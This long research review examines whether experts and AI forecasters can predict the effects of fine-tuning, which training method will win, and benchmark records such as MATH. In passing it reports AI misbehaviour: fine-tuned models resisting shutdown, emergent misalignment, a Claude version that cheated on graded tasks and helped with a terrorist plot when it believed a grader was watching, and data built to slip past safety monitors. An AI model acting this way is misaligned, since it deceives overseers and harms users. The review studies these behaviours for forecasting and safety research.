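The researchers beat random guessing under both keys, but not by much. The 95% interval around each margin is about 14 points wide, and for the smaller margin it runs from about 1 to 15 points. Their skill score, based on accuracy, was about a tenth of the way from random guessing to perfect prediction under the strict key and about a quarter of the way under the generous one.

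By the generous key, they did worse than the constant answer in the last row. That comparison is a little unfair, because no participant could have known that two-thirds of the datasets would make the model resist shutdown, but it does show that the generous key rewards predicting resistance every time. The Transluce team believes that the untuned model often met questions about shutdown with disclaimers or stock refusals, and that further training made it more willing to engage. For a later version of the collection, the team found that training on ordinary data was enough to pass the original threshold for some behaviours. They then trained 40 models on random samples of ordinary data and set the threshold at three standard deviations above the average of those models.

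Under the generous key, researchers get credit for predicting effects that have little to do with the particular dataset, while under the strict key some true predictions count as wrong. Seventy of the researchers' 105 right answers named a behaviour other than the target. These answers covered seven behaviours, and none accounted for more than a third of them, so the researchers weren't just guessing the same behaviour repeatedly. The strict key is probably the better test of whether researchers noticed something in the data, and by that measure they noticed a little.

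### Time, confidence and difficulty

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the weak result. Participants spent a median of 2.6 minutes per dataset, on top of the attention check, and in 35% of trials they opened more than the first ten examples. In the other 65%, though, they guessed from only ten of the 150 examples. Somebody responsible for a real training run could spend a day on the data, and the study doesn't show how much that would help.

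Accuracy rose with stated confidence, though the most common rating was only "educated guess". The Transluce team describes the participants as calibrated, but calibration in the strict sense requires probabilities, not labels such as "educated guess". The ratings do show that participants had some idea which of their answers were better, which helps anyone deciding whether to act on a forecast.

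The researchers predicted much better on easy datasets than on hard ones. To measure difficulty before the study, the team had three language models pick from the same eight behaviours for every dataset and counted how many missed the target. By the generous key, the researchers scored 24 points above chance on the datasets that all three models got right, but only 5 points above on those that all three missed. They also did better when the data looked less ordinary. They scored 22 points above chance on the third of the datasets that looked least like real training data, and 7 points above on the third that looked most like it.

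People have some ability to predict side effects, mostly when the training data contains clues. The researchers had few clues in the most ordinary-looking data, which is the kind a company would normally train on.

### How typical were these datasets?

The average of 63% does not estimate how often a researcher would foresee the side effects of an ordinary fine-tuning run, because the team had searched for datasets that would defeat a reader. About half of the 64 came from an evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote descriptions of datasets and the best descriptions survived. The search scored each description by

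$$\text{fitness} = \bar{b}^{\,0.8} \times \bar{E}^{\,0.2}$$

where $\bar{b}$ measures how harmless the resulting data looked to language-model judges and $\bar{E}$ how often the trained model showed the target behaviour. Doubling $\bar{E}$ raises the fitness by 15%, and doubling $\bar{b}$ raises it by 74%. The search therefore favoured data that hid its effect well over data that had a strong effect.

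The team chose the study's 64 datasets by difficulty from the resulting collection of 6,575. For each behaviour, they took two datasets that none of the three models had identified, two that only one had, two that exactly two had, and two that all three had. This fixed the models' average accuracy on the 64 datasets at 50% by the strict key before any person took part. It gave the human study a good spread of easy and hard cases, but a different mixture would have changed the researchers' average accuracy.

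The participants also knew more than a developer would. They knew that each dataset had caused one of eight listed behaviours, and they couldn't answer "none of these". A developer has no such list before a real run, and most of the time the right forecast may be that nothing alarming will happen. Surprises do occur in real training, and the paper cites Anthropic's finding that a dataset of business skills, part of the training of Claude Opus 4.7, had made the deployed model more dishonest. But the study can't show how often this happens, because it included only datasets that had produced surprising behaviour.

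Some of the side effects were also unreliable. The team retrained the model on 540 datasets from the later version of the collection, which covers 18 behaviours, and 66% of them again passed the stricter bar for their own target. Each dataset had entered the collection on the basis of one run, so some that had barely cleared the bar were bound to miss it on a repeat. Most of the failures were datasets with weak effects, and the strength of the effect in the first run correlated at 0.96 with its strength in the second. A forecaster can therefore be right about a dataset's tendency and still be marked wrong because a borderline effect fell just above or below the threshold.

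Most of the effects nevertheless came from the data rather than from quirks of one small model. The team fine-tuned five other models, of 1 to 14 billion weights, on the same datasets, and 72% of the datasets raised their target behaviour in all five. The share was 84% for datasets that the three language models had identified and 53% for those that all three had missed. These results make it reasonable to ask people to predict side effects from the data alone, although the most surprising effects were also the least consistent across models.

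### What a rating of surprise can show

Emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025, drew the most attention to the side effects of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model suggested that a bored user try expired medicines, and it named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Before publishing, Betley and colleagues surveyed researchers on how surprising they found the result, but this is weaker evidence than a forecast.

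A surprise rating differs from a forecast because the rater already knows the result. Someone who would have given the outcome a 5% chance and someone who would have given it 40% may both tick "very surprising", and no later event can show either to be wrong. Hindsight also makes results seem less surprising, because an explanation is easy to find once the answer is known. Mixing real results with invented ones helps show whether people find the true result more surprising than a false one, but it still doesn't give a probability that anyone could score.

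After participants in the Transluce study had made their predictions, the team showed them what each dataset had done and asked them to rate how surprising it was on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating rose from 2.7, near the middle of the scale, for the datasets that the language models had found easiest to 3.4 for the hardest. The correlation between difficulty and surprise was 0.21, or 0.15 when the team measured difficulty by the generous key, so the ratings separated easy datasets from hard ones only weakly.

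Unlike a test with eight options, surprise ratings can register an outcome that nobody would have thought to list. Emergent misalignment was probably such an outcome in early 2025. Forecasters who had never imagined it could not have given it a probability, so the test would not have recorded their error.

Fine-tuning results can still be hard to forecast after an earlier surprise. Many people concluded from the 2025 result that training a model to do one bad thing makes it bad in general. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of them malformed or impossible, so that cheating was rewarded. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model readily cheated and hacked when a task involved benchmarks or grading. On other questions it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot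 unless the prompt said that a grader was watching. Someone who applied the 2025 conclusion would have forecast broad misbehaviour and been wrong about most of it.

### How large was the effect?

Sceptics have replied that the effect is often small and that harmless data can produce it too. *Position* (2026), which argues that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence, fine-tuned one model on aesthetic preferences and another on crude, scatological ones. Neither dataset contained anything malicious. Each model then answered eight open questions from the original study 150 times. A language model graded the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent and scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

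By this measure, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) were misaligned after training on the aesthetic data, and 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) after training on the scatological data. The paper compares these rates with the 4.0% that an earlier study found after training on deliberately malicious code. If ordinary changes of style produce about as many misaligned answers as malicious code does, researchers surprised by the malicious code result may be reacting to the idea of malicious training data rather than to the misalignment rate. The comparison is rough, though, because the models and training differed between the studies.

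Other fine-tuned models misbehave far more often. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data, on 168 questions outside those subjects, with eight answers to each. The shares of misaligned answers were 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%. A forecast that fine-tuning "will cause emergent misalignment" would be right whether the rate was 4% or 35%, so a useful forecast would have to give the rate.

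The rate of misbehaviour after fine-tuning is hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) introduces EMERGE, a benchmark that scores different kinds of misbehaviour separately, and finds that the kinds and sizes of change vary considerably between models. Deception rose most consistently. Coherence fell in every model and some models lost ability, so a single overall score can make a model that has become worse at answering look malicious. The benchmark used one random seed for each combination of model and dataset, so its error bars leave out much of the variation between runs.

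These criticisms weaken the claim that researchers failed to foresee something dramatic, since in some models the effect appeared in only a few answers in a hundred. A correct numerical forecast is also harder to make, because the measured rate depends on the questions, the grader and the threshold as well as the training data.

### Forecasting whether anything will go wrong

Before a run, a developer mostly needs to know whether a bad side effect will appear at all. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee, Sucholutsky and Korbak, September 2026) turns this into more than 5,000 questions with checkable answers. Its forecasters are language models and statistical predictors, not people. It complements the human study by defining the outcome more strictly and showing what information a forecaster would need.

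For each question, forecasters give the probability that fine-tuning one of 17 models on one of 32 datasets will increase one of 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). To determine the outcomes, the team wrote 200 multiple-choice items for each kind of misbehaviour, each with exactly one misaligned option, and sampled 20 answers per item before and after fine-tuning. The answer is "yes" only if the model chooses the misaligned option significantly more often after fine-tuning, according to a paired statistical test, and the increase exceeds the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model.

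The second condition matters because, with 200 items, a shift of about half a percentage point could pass a significance test. In the Transluce study, many behaviours also seem to be induced unless researchers subtract the effects of ordinary training. In *Alignment Forecasting*, only about 22% of the test cases count as "yes".

Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 answers that show a particular fault in a particular subject, written so that a safety monitor would miss the fault. Six hold harmless questions and answers. The other sixteen come from two real collections of training data and are either clean or contain 10, 25 or 50% faulty examples. The team kept the five strongest models and some of the datasets out of the forecasters' training, then tested the forecasters on 426 questions that each paired a new model with a new dataset. This imitates the situation of a company that has studied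 its weaker models and must predict how a stronger one will respond.

The best forecaster breaks the problem into four numbers, all available before the run, and combines them by logistic regression:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1\alpha + w_2\gamma + w_3 B + w_4 b)}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is how often the misbehaviour appeared in earlier runs. To get $\gamma$, a language model samples 100 to 200 rows of the dataset and writes a report on their faults, and a second step rates how coherently the data pushes towards the misbehaviour in question. *B* is the dataset's highest such rating for any of the 16 misbehaviours, and *b* is how often the untuned model already picks the misaligned option. The weights $w$ come from the training questions.

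AUROC, one of the measures in the table below, is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen "yes" case than to a randomly chosen "no" case. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant forecast of 22% | 0.5 | about 0.17 |
| Frontier language models asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 | |
| Open model trained on past outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 |
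| GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, given the four numbers | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Regression on the four numbers | 0.801 | 0.134 |

The regression is useful but far from reliable. Its Brier score is about a fifth better than the constant forecast's, and its predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 5 percentage points on average. On a test set with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" cases, it was right 69.7% of the time.

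The regression relied almost entirely on *B*, the strength of the dataset's worst push in any direction, which correlated at 0.79 with the number of misbehaviours that later appeared. The choice of dataset mattered more than the model or the kind of misbehaviour. Someone reading training data may therefore predict better by judging how corrupt it is overall than by looking for the particular fault they fear. This approach suits datasets with visible faults, but it would have helped much less with Transluce's data about stew and printers, which contained nothing visibly corrupt.

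Accuracy in the two studies also depended on the form of the question. When it knew that some behaviour had appeared, GPT-5.6 Sol named the target behaviour in 57% of its trials on the human study's datasets, against 21% for the researchers. Asked directly whether a given misbehaviour would appear at all, the same model was right 48.8% of the time on the balanced test, no better than chance. Nobody seems to have asked researchers this second question. They might also do worse on it than on the eight-way choice, or they might do better because they could say "nothing will happen".

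*Alignment Forecasting* uses multiple-choice items as a stand-in for behaviour in conversation. When the team used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from a real dataset, the trained models usually did better on these items than models trained on the unfiltered data. In longer simulated conversations, the advantage was too small to distinguish from noise. All the runs used supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, so the results may not hold for reinforcement fine-tuning or much larger datasets.

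### Numerical forecasts of a score

There is even less direct evidence on task scores. Two literature searches found no study in which experts recorded a numerical prediction of a particular fine-tuned model's score before the run, though one may exist. The closest example is probably the failed prediction that Kirouane and Petrocheilos recorded in their Greek project, but that was a single forecast, made by the people running the experiment, about the difference between two runs.

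Two studies from late 2026 do collect numerical forecasts, but from machines rather than people. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, collected 682 real training runs, 150 of them fine-tuning runs. The forecaster sees the settings, a description, parts of the code and the first 20% of the run's curve, then predicts eight later points, giving a median and an 80% range for each. This imitates a researcher deciding whether to stop a run, which happens after a company has decided whether to train at all. For the fine-tuning runs, the curve shows training loss, the quantity that training lowers, rather than the score on the task. A run whose loss falls steadily can still produce a model that answers in the wrong format.

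*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question because its forecasters predict a test score before training starts. For eight past machine-learning competitions, such as flagging toxic comments and predicting taxi fares, language models proposed 288 changes to working solutions. The forecaster receives the task, the current code and its score, the proposed change and the edited code, and then predicts the new score. Because the competitions use different scoring scales, the team divides each change in score by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of all the actual changes in that competition. A predicted change of $+1\sigma$ is then an equally large improvement relative to what is usual for the competition, whether the score is in dollars of taxi fare or in accuracy.

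Many of these changes have nothing to do with fine-tuning a language model. One of them added a second model to a simple word-count classifier and averaged the two. However, the same design could be used with human experts almost unchanged. Such a study would need an idea's result not to vary with who carried it out, because otherwise a forecast based on the description would have no definite target. Bansal and colleagues checked this by having two different language models carry out the same 66 ideas. For 58 of them, the two results were within $0.25\sigma$ of each other, and 25 of those pairs were identical. The exceptions were mostly ideas that left choices open, such as which extra data to use, and runs that one of the models cut short.

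A version for people would need a few additions. Each forecaster would have to give an interval as well as a number, so that the organisers could measure coverage. The organisers would have to repeat each run with several seeds to find the noise floor, tell every forecaster the model's score before fine-tuning, and compare the forecasts with the usual gain from earlier runs. The study would need modest time and compute by the standards of the field. The Transluce team estimated 50 minutes per participant, and its model was small enough for the team to train thousands of versions.

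## Can experts tell in advance which training method will score higher?

A developer choosing between two ways of training a model doesn't need to know what either will score, only which will score higher. This should be the easier forecast. Someone who thinks too highly of the base model will overrate both methods, and the mistake drops out of the comparison. If the errors of the two forecasts each have a standard deviation *s* and correlate at $\rho$, the error in the forecast gap between the methods has a standard deviation of

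$$s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

With *s* = 10 points and a correlation of 0.9, an expert would misjudge the gap by about 4.5 points. That is accurate enough to pick the better method when it is much better, but when the true gap is 2 points, the expert would pick correctly only about two times in three.

### Twenty-five experts and 45 pairs of methods

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested people on this question in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They collected papers from large AI conferences and had a language model extract each paper's research goal, the methods it compared and the results. The model also summarised each method and was told to leave out the results. Papers often describe rival methods briefly and sometimes unfairly, so the team fetched each rival method's own paper before summarising the method.

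They paired methods only within the same paper, because scores from different papers may reflect different settings. The winner was the method that scored higher on more benchmarks. They dropped ties and any pair with fewer than three benchmarks, which left 1,585 test pairs. Sixteen students checked these against the original papers, and the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5% over four rounds.

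For the human test, the team chose 45 pairs from five areas of language processing: long texts, alignment, reasoning, agents and efficient models. Each area had five researchers with a relevant background. About two-thirds of the 25 had published on their assigned topic, and they had written 18.6 papers on average. They saw the two summaries and the research goal, including the benchmarks and their scoring, but no code or early results. For each pair, they said whether they had read about either method, picked a winner and explained their choice. This took 9.1 minutes per pair on average. The team discarded three answers from people who already knew both methods.

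The majority vote of the five experts was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, compared with 50% expected from guessing. With so few pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 35% to 63%, so the experts could have modest skill, but a high level of skill is unlikely. The pairs covered many kinds of method, including ways of bypassing a model's safeguards, so this is evidence about machine-learning experiments in general.

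Wen and colleagues also report a higher figure of 60%, which counts only the best expert in each area, but they picked those experts by their scores on the same pairs. If five people guessed by coin toss on nine pairs, the highest scorer would be right 69% of the time on average, so the 60% is not evidence of skill.

The experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time. Five people guessing by independent coin tosses would agree with theirs about 69% of the time, rather than 50%, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. The experts shared some opinions about what makes a method work, but these didn't help them predict which method would score higher on these pairs.

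### Why did they do so badly?

Experts in other fields have beaten chance at similar tasks. According to The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes*, 171 neuroscientists were right 63.4% of the time about the results of studies in their field. But Wen and colleagues describe that test as telling a real abstract from an altered copy, which is easier than comparing two methods on their merits.

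Every pair came from a published paper, which may have made the experts' task harder or easier. Methods that fail badly rarely get into conference papers, even as rivals, so most pairs probably compared two respectable methods. But researchers usually publish a new method when it beats the old ones, so an expert who could recognise the paper's own method and always chose it might have done well. The study didn't test the experts on unpublished methods, so it is unknown whether this selection raised or lowered their accuracy.

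Short summaries may also leave out details that decide the result. Bansal and colleagues tested this by showing language models an idea with and without the code that implemented it. The three strongest models predicted worse without the code, but most of the differences were within the margin of error. The summaries used by Wen and colleagues must have contained some useful information, because a language model that the team fine-tuned on past results, and that could look up older papers, picked the winner in 77% of the full test set. Missing detail probably does make prediction harder, but only slightly. It is unknown whether an expert would have found more in the same summaries in two hours than in nine minutes.

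The experts may also have been too impressed by complicated methods. Wen and colleagues found that people were often misled on pairs where the more mathematical method had lost. Favoring complexity doesn't seem to help in machine learning. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents? (2026)*, a rule that always picked the more complex of two solutions to a machine-learning problem was right in 50.8% of 18,438 comparisons.

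A reported win can also depend on how carefully researchers tuned each method. *Learning Rate Matters (2026)* re-tested ten versions of LoRA, searching widely for good settings for each. Plain LoRA often matched or beat its supposed improvements, and the paper concludes that badly chosen learning rates had given "a false sense of LoRA advancements". Pairing methods from the same paper, as Wen and colleagues did, removes differences between laboratories, but researchers may still be tempted to tune their own method more carefully than its rival.

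Luck adds to this. Suppose that two methods truly differ by $\Delta$ points and that runs of each vary with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a paper reports one run of each on one test, the better method wins with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. With the 4.4-point variation of the Greek models, a method that is truly 2 points better wins only 63% of such contests, and one that is 6.3 points better wins 84%. Somebody who knew the true ranking of every pair would still get many "wrong". Counting wins over several benchmarks helps a little, but a bad run can lower all of a model's scores together.

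Wrong labels pull measured accuracy towards 50%. An expert who picks the truly better method with probability *p*, judged by labels of which a share *e* are wrong, appears to be right with probability

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e$$

If a fifth of the labels were wrong, a true accuracy of 70% would look like 62%, which is just inside the interval around the experts' result. So tuning and luck could hide a fair amount of skill, but only if the experts also scored low by chance on these 45 pairs. Nobody has re-run the 45 comparisons with equal tuning, so the size of *e* is a guess.

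### When nobody runs the experiment

Experts may agree on which methods are worth trying even when they can't say which will score higher. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured this agreement for research proposals in AI safety. They recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience, and had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals answering 45 questions. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a "correct" answer in TASTE is one that matches an experienced researcher's preference rather than a measured result.

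Four researchers worked on each question. Each spent about 18 minutes alone scoring its three proposals from 1 to 5, then about 12 minutes discussing disagreements with a partner, and then revised their scores. Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of someone in the other pair 53% of the time. After discussion it was 49%, so discussion did not by itself bring researchers closer to colleagues outside their pair. Agreement after discussion was notably higher, at 68%, only for the 65 of 353 comparisons where researchers called their judgements strongly confident.

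Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from the clearest cases. They kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher had scored them at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about both after discussion. They also let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs. They estimate human agreement on the resulting 92 pairs at 77%. Often no second researcher had scored both proposals, so they compared one score for each, drawn at random from the other pair of researchers who had discussed it. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

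The 77% figure therefore covers only pairs in which someone was already sure and saw a big difference. Across all proposals, agreement was close to chance.

Even strong agreement among experts would not show that the proposals they prefer work better. *The Judge Knows When It Knows (2026)* reports an example from outside AI research. Fifteen practitioners looked at screenshots from 50 A/B tests, experiments that show different versions of a page to different users, and predicted which version had won. Their agreement was well above chance (0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but they were right only 48.5% of the time, and 49.3% when they felt highly confident. A majority vote got 24 of the 50 tests right, because voting can't correct mistakes that most voters share.

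The recordings of the TASTE discussions show why safety researchers disagreed.

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, novelty and ease | 21% |
| One researcher had misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
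| Unclear how far the proposal should answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Only the disagreements in the top row are about something like a forecast, and an experiment could settle them. Nearly a third of all the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or gaps in knowledge, which suggests that nine or ten minutes is too little time for this kind of judgement.

### Thirty ideas that somebody did run

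Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested researchers' ideas whether or not they looked publishable. They collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had each published on a relevant problem and had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each participant chose the kind of misbehaviour they were most confident of reducing, and had up to eight hours per idea to design a training method that would reduce it in a small model (2 to 7 billion weights). A second expert reviewed every design for soundness. The team then built the accepted ideas as written, ran each with three random seeds and measured the result.

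For each safety benchmark *b*, the score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closed:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The overall score was the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, which penalizes uneven results. An idea that closed 60%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 29%, while one that closed 60%, 40% and 0% would score zero. Ideas also scored zero if the trained model became clearly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.

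An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives the best human result for each problem.

| Misbehaviour | Ideas | Best share of gap closed, before the ability check | Did any idea score above zero after the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 6 | 68% | yes |
| Power seeking | 1 | 23% | no |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 3 | 15% | yes |
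| Sycophancy | 4 | 12% | yes |
| Jailbreaks (giving in to prompts built to defeat safeguards) | 7 | 10% | yes |
| Reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the real goal) | 5 | 0% | no |
| Social bias | 4 | 0% | no |

At least ten of the 30 ideas scored zero, even though a specialist had chosen each one, worked it out in detail and got it past a reviewer.

This is suggestive but incomplete evidence about whether researchers can predict which methods will work. Submitting an idea implies some belief that it will work, but nobody asked the researchers how strongly they believed it. A researcher who gave an idea a one-in-three chance of success made no error if it failed. First attempts often fail in ordinary research too, but researchers can then adjust the settings and try again, which the rules here didn't allow. One proposer described the suggested settings as "starting values to tune".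 Chen and colleagues do not treat their comparison with AI agents as direct, because the agents could revise their methods.

In that comparison, the agents gained their advantage by running experiments and keeping what worked. Their early ideas were usually no better than the best human one. Teams of five agents tried about 150 methods per problem and eventually beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours. Their winning scores were also partly luck, since each was the best of about 150 noisy results. On deception, the best human idea and the best AI idea were both based on training the model to give its own honest answer even under pressure. The researcher had foreseen the right kind of method but couldn't have known without running experiments which refinements would add the most.

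The differences between the human ideas were large. According to Anthropic, the six deception ideas closed 20% of the gap on average. Since the best idea that passed the ability check closed at least 51%, the other five must have averaged no more than about 14%. An expert ranking ought to succeed when differences are this large, unlike in the close contests between published methods. The team could have had a pool of specialists rank the six finished designs before training, which would have measured foresight much better than the scores do.

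### The right order and the right number

Suppose two methods score 81% and 85%. One forecaster had predicted 62% and 70%, and another 84% and 83%. The first was off by 17 points on average but chose the better method, while the second was off by only 2.5 points but chose the worse one. A test like the one Wen and colleagues ran would count the first forecaster as right and the second as wrong, but the second would do better on mean absolute error.

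There is no comparable data on people making both kinds of forecast for the same runs. *TasteVal (2026)* compares the research judgement of AI systems with that of human experts, but its numerical predictions of experiment scores come only from the models. Bansal and colleagues also used language models as forecasters. The models correctly predicted the direction of a proposed change's effect on a working machine-learning solution for 69% to 82% of ideas. The best of them, Claude Opus 5.5, was much weaker at predicting the size of the effect. When the actual improvement was $2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the typical spread of changes in that competition, it forecast about $1.2\sigma$. All five models underestimated large changes.

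The directions of those changes were probably easier to predict than the winners in published papers, because Bansal and colleagues had asked for half of the changes to lower the score. Accuracy also rose when they excluded changes smaller than $0.25\sigma$, where the sign may depend on which examples were in the test set.

Forecasts that get the size of the gains wrong can still help choose between methods. Under a simple bell-curve model, if a forecaster's predictions share a fraction $R^2$ of their variation with the actual results, picking its top-rated idea from many will achieve on average $\sqrt{R^2}$ of the gain from the best idea. Claude Opus 5.5 had an $R^2$ of 0.49, so it would achieve 70% of that gain, though it would predict a smaller gain than it got.

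A ranking of training methods may also not hold on other tests. Chen and colleagues had one team of agents improve a model on a single prompt-injection benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but on two others for the same problem it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, the negative figure meaning that the model got worse. An expert who had correctly predicted the winner on the first benchmark could have been wrong about the other two.

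A company that has already decided to fine-tune can choose a method using only a forecast of how the methods will rank, as long as the test resembles the job. A company still deciding whether to pay for fine-tuning needs a forecast of the score itself, as does a safety team that wants to know whether a tuned model will cross a danger threshold.

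## How well have forecasters predicted scores on particular benchmarks?

People have forecast benchmark records far more often than the results of single fine-tuning runs, though forecasts of records are only indirect evidence about such runs. The best-documented wrong forecast is closer to fine-tuning than most, because the record was set by a single large model that Google had trained further on mathematics.

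### One model, a day before the deadline

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores models would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasts came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Two of the benchmarks tested language models. MATH consists of free-response problems from school mathematics contests. Computer science undergraduates who tried them scored between 40% and 90%, while the best model at the time scored 6.9%. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, from school to professional level.

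The forecasters' median prediction for MATH in June 2022 was 12.7%. According to *Language models surprised us*, an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, they thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. On 29 June 2022, a day before the deadline, Google published Minerva, which scored 50.3%, 37.6 points above the median and far outside the forecasters' 90% interval.

The low forecast had some basis. MATH's creators had reported that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and that substantial progress would need better methods. They were right, but those methods arrived only about a year later. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes how Minerva worked. Google took PaLM, a general language model with 540 billion weights, and trained it further on 26 billion tokens (word fragments) of scientific papers and mathematical web pages. This training text kept the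 formulas that earlier collections of web text had often removed. Minerva wrote out its reasoning step by step, answered each problem many times, and submitted its most common answer. A version with 62 billion weights scored only 7 points lower, so size mattered much less than these methods.

This was fine-tuning on an unusually large scale, and the voting made its result hard to foresee. Taking the most common answer to each problem added almost 17 points, so one answer per problem would have scored about 33%. Someone who knew the model and the training text in advance would still have had to guess how Google would use the model.

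The size of the miss also depended on timing. Until Minerva appeared, the best published score was still about 7%, though the Minerva paper mentions an unpublished result of around 20%. If the deadline had been two days earlier, the forecast would have been about 6 points too high, judged by published results. But the forecasters' longer-range predictions were also much too low. They expected 52% by June 2025, and the best score came within two points of that three years early. Steinhardt had thought even 52% was bold, and wrote in 2021 that his own range might not have reached 50%.

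The other three benchmarks went better.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 too low |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model (CIFAR-10) | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 too high |
| Recognising actions in video (Something Something v2) | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 too low |

The average error was 13.5 points, about 70% of it from MATH. Scores fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals on the two language benchmarks but inside them on the two vision benchmarks.

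Low effort and restrictive software may have affected Hypermind's forecasts, but they don't explain why Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH record would pass 50.3% by 2026. Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 for that separate forecast, and Samotsvety's software didn't limit how wide a forecast could be, as Hypermind's did. Hypermind's prize for each benchmark was $5,000 over four years, shared among 60 to 70 people, or roughly $20 per person for each year's forecast.

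### The next rounds

Forecasters did much better at predicting the records for June 2023, which were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. The table gives forecasts made in July 2022, soon after Minerva was announced, including some by Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions.

| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind median | 64.1 | 72.5 |
| Metaculus median | 74 | close to Steinhardt's |
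| Steinhardt's median | 73 | 82 |
| Past trend, slowed down by judgement | 71 | 85 |
| Past trend at full speed | 85 | 89 |
| Result | 69.6 | 86.4 |

Steinhardt made both forecasts in a one-hour session with a research group, which looked at the problem from several directions. One was whether anyone would publish a better model at all. Six language models had set broad new records since the start of 2019, about 1.7 a year. If such models arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance of none in the next year is

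$$e^{-1.7} \approx 0.18$$

The group then listed possible sources of improvement on MATH. For example, a better way of choosing among the model's many answers might add 8 points and conceivably 25, more training on mathematical text about 5, and better step-by-step prompting 3 to 5. Steinhardt expected a gain of 21 points if a large company worked on the problem, with an 80% chance that the gain would be no more than 28.

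The slowed-down trend in the table missed by 1.4 points on each benchmark, less than Steinhardt's final medians did. But it relied on Steinhardt's guess that progress on MATH, which had averaged 2.9 points a month, would continue at 60% of that pace, because progress on other datasets had usually slowed after an initial jump. Without that slowdown, the trend overshot by more than 15 points.

Steinhardt's total was nearly right, even though the gains came partly from sources other than the ones he expected. The record of 69.6% belonged to a fine-tuned version of GPT-4, which was trained on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, far less than Minerva's 26 billion. Its developers also fine-tuned it on worked solutions with one step per line, only to teach it a layout that was easy to check. Steinhardt later estimated that this formatting stage had raised the score by about 8 points.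 Better selection among answers, which he had rated the largest source of gain, added nothing to the record. The same project gained about 10 more points that way, but it had used training data that the contest's rules excluded.

Forecasts didn't always improve with more information. The last Metaculus median for MATH in June 2023 was 76.3%, further from the actual result of 69.6% than the forecast of a year earlier. The middle half of the forecast distribution ran from 70.7% to 79.5%, according to Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, so the result fell just below it.

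In 2021, Hypermind forecasters predicted that the record accuracy on the MATH dataset would be 31% in June 2024 and 52% in June 2025, the contest's last two rounds. The first forecast was at least 38 points too low, because the record had already passed 69% by June 2023. Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) put the record at 94.8% on 1 January 2025, so the second was at least 42 points too low. Even after seeing Minerva, Metaculus users forecast 88% for June 2025, which was at least 6 points too low.

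On the Metaculus question about January 2025, the final median forecast was 95.05% and the result was 94.8%. The close match mainly shows that forecasters had followed the news, because they could change their answers until the day the question closed, and the best score was public by then.

### Superforecasters against domain experts

The MATH contests involved different people using different software, which makes it hard to compare kinds of forecaster. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the same questions to 169 participants in two groups: domain experts, who worked on AI or another of the tournament's subjects, and superforecasters, who had a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments.

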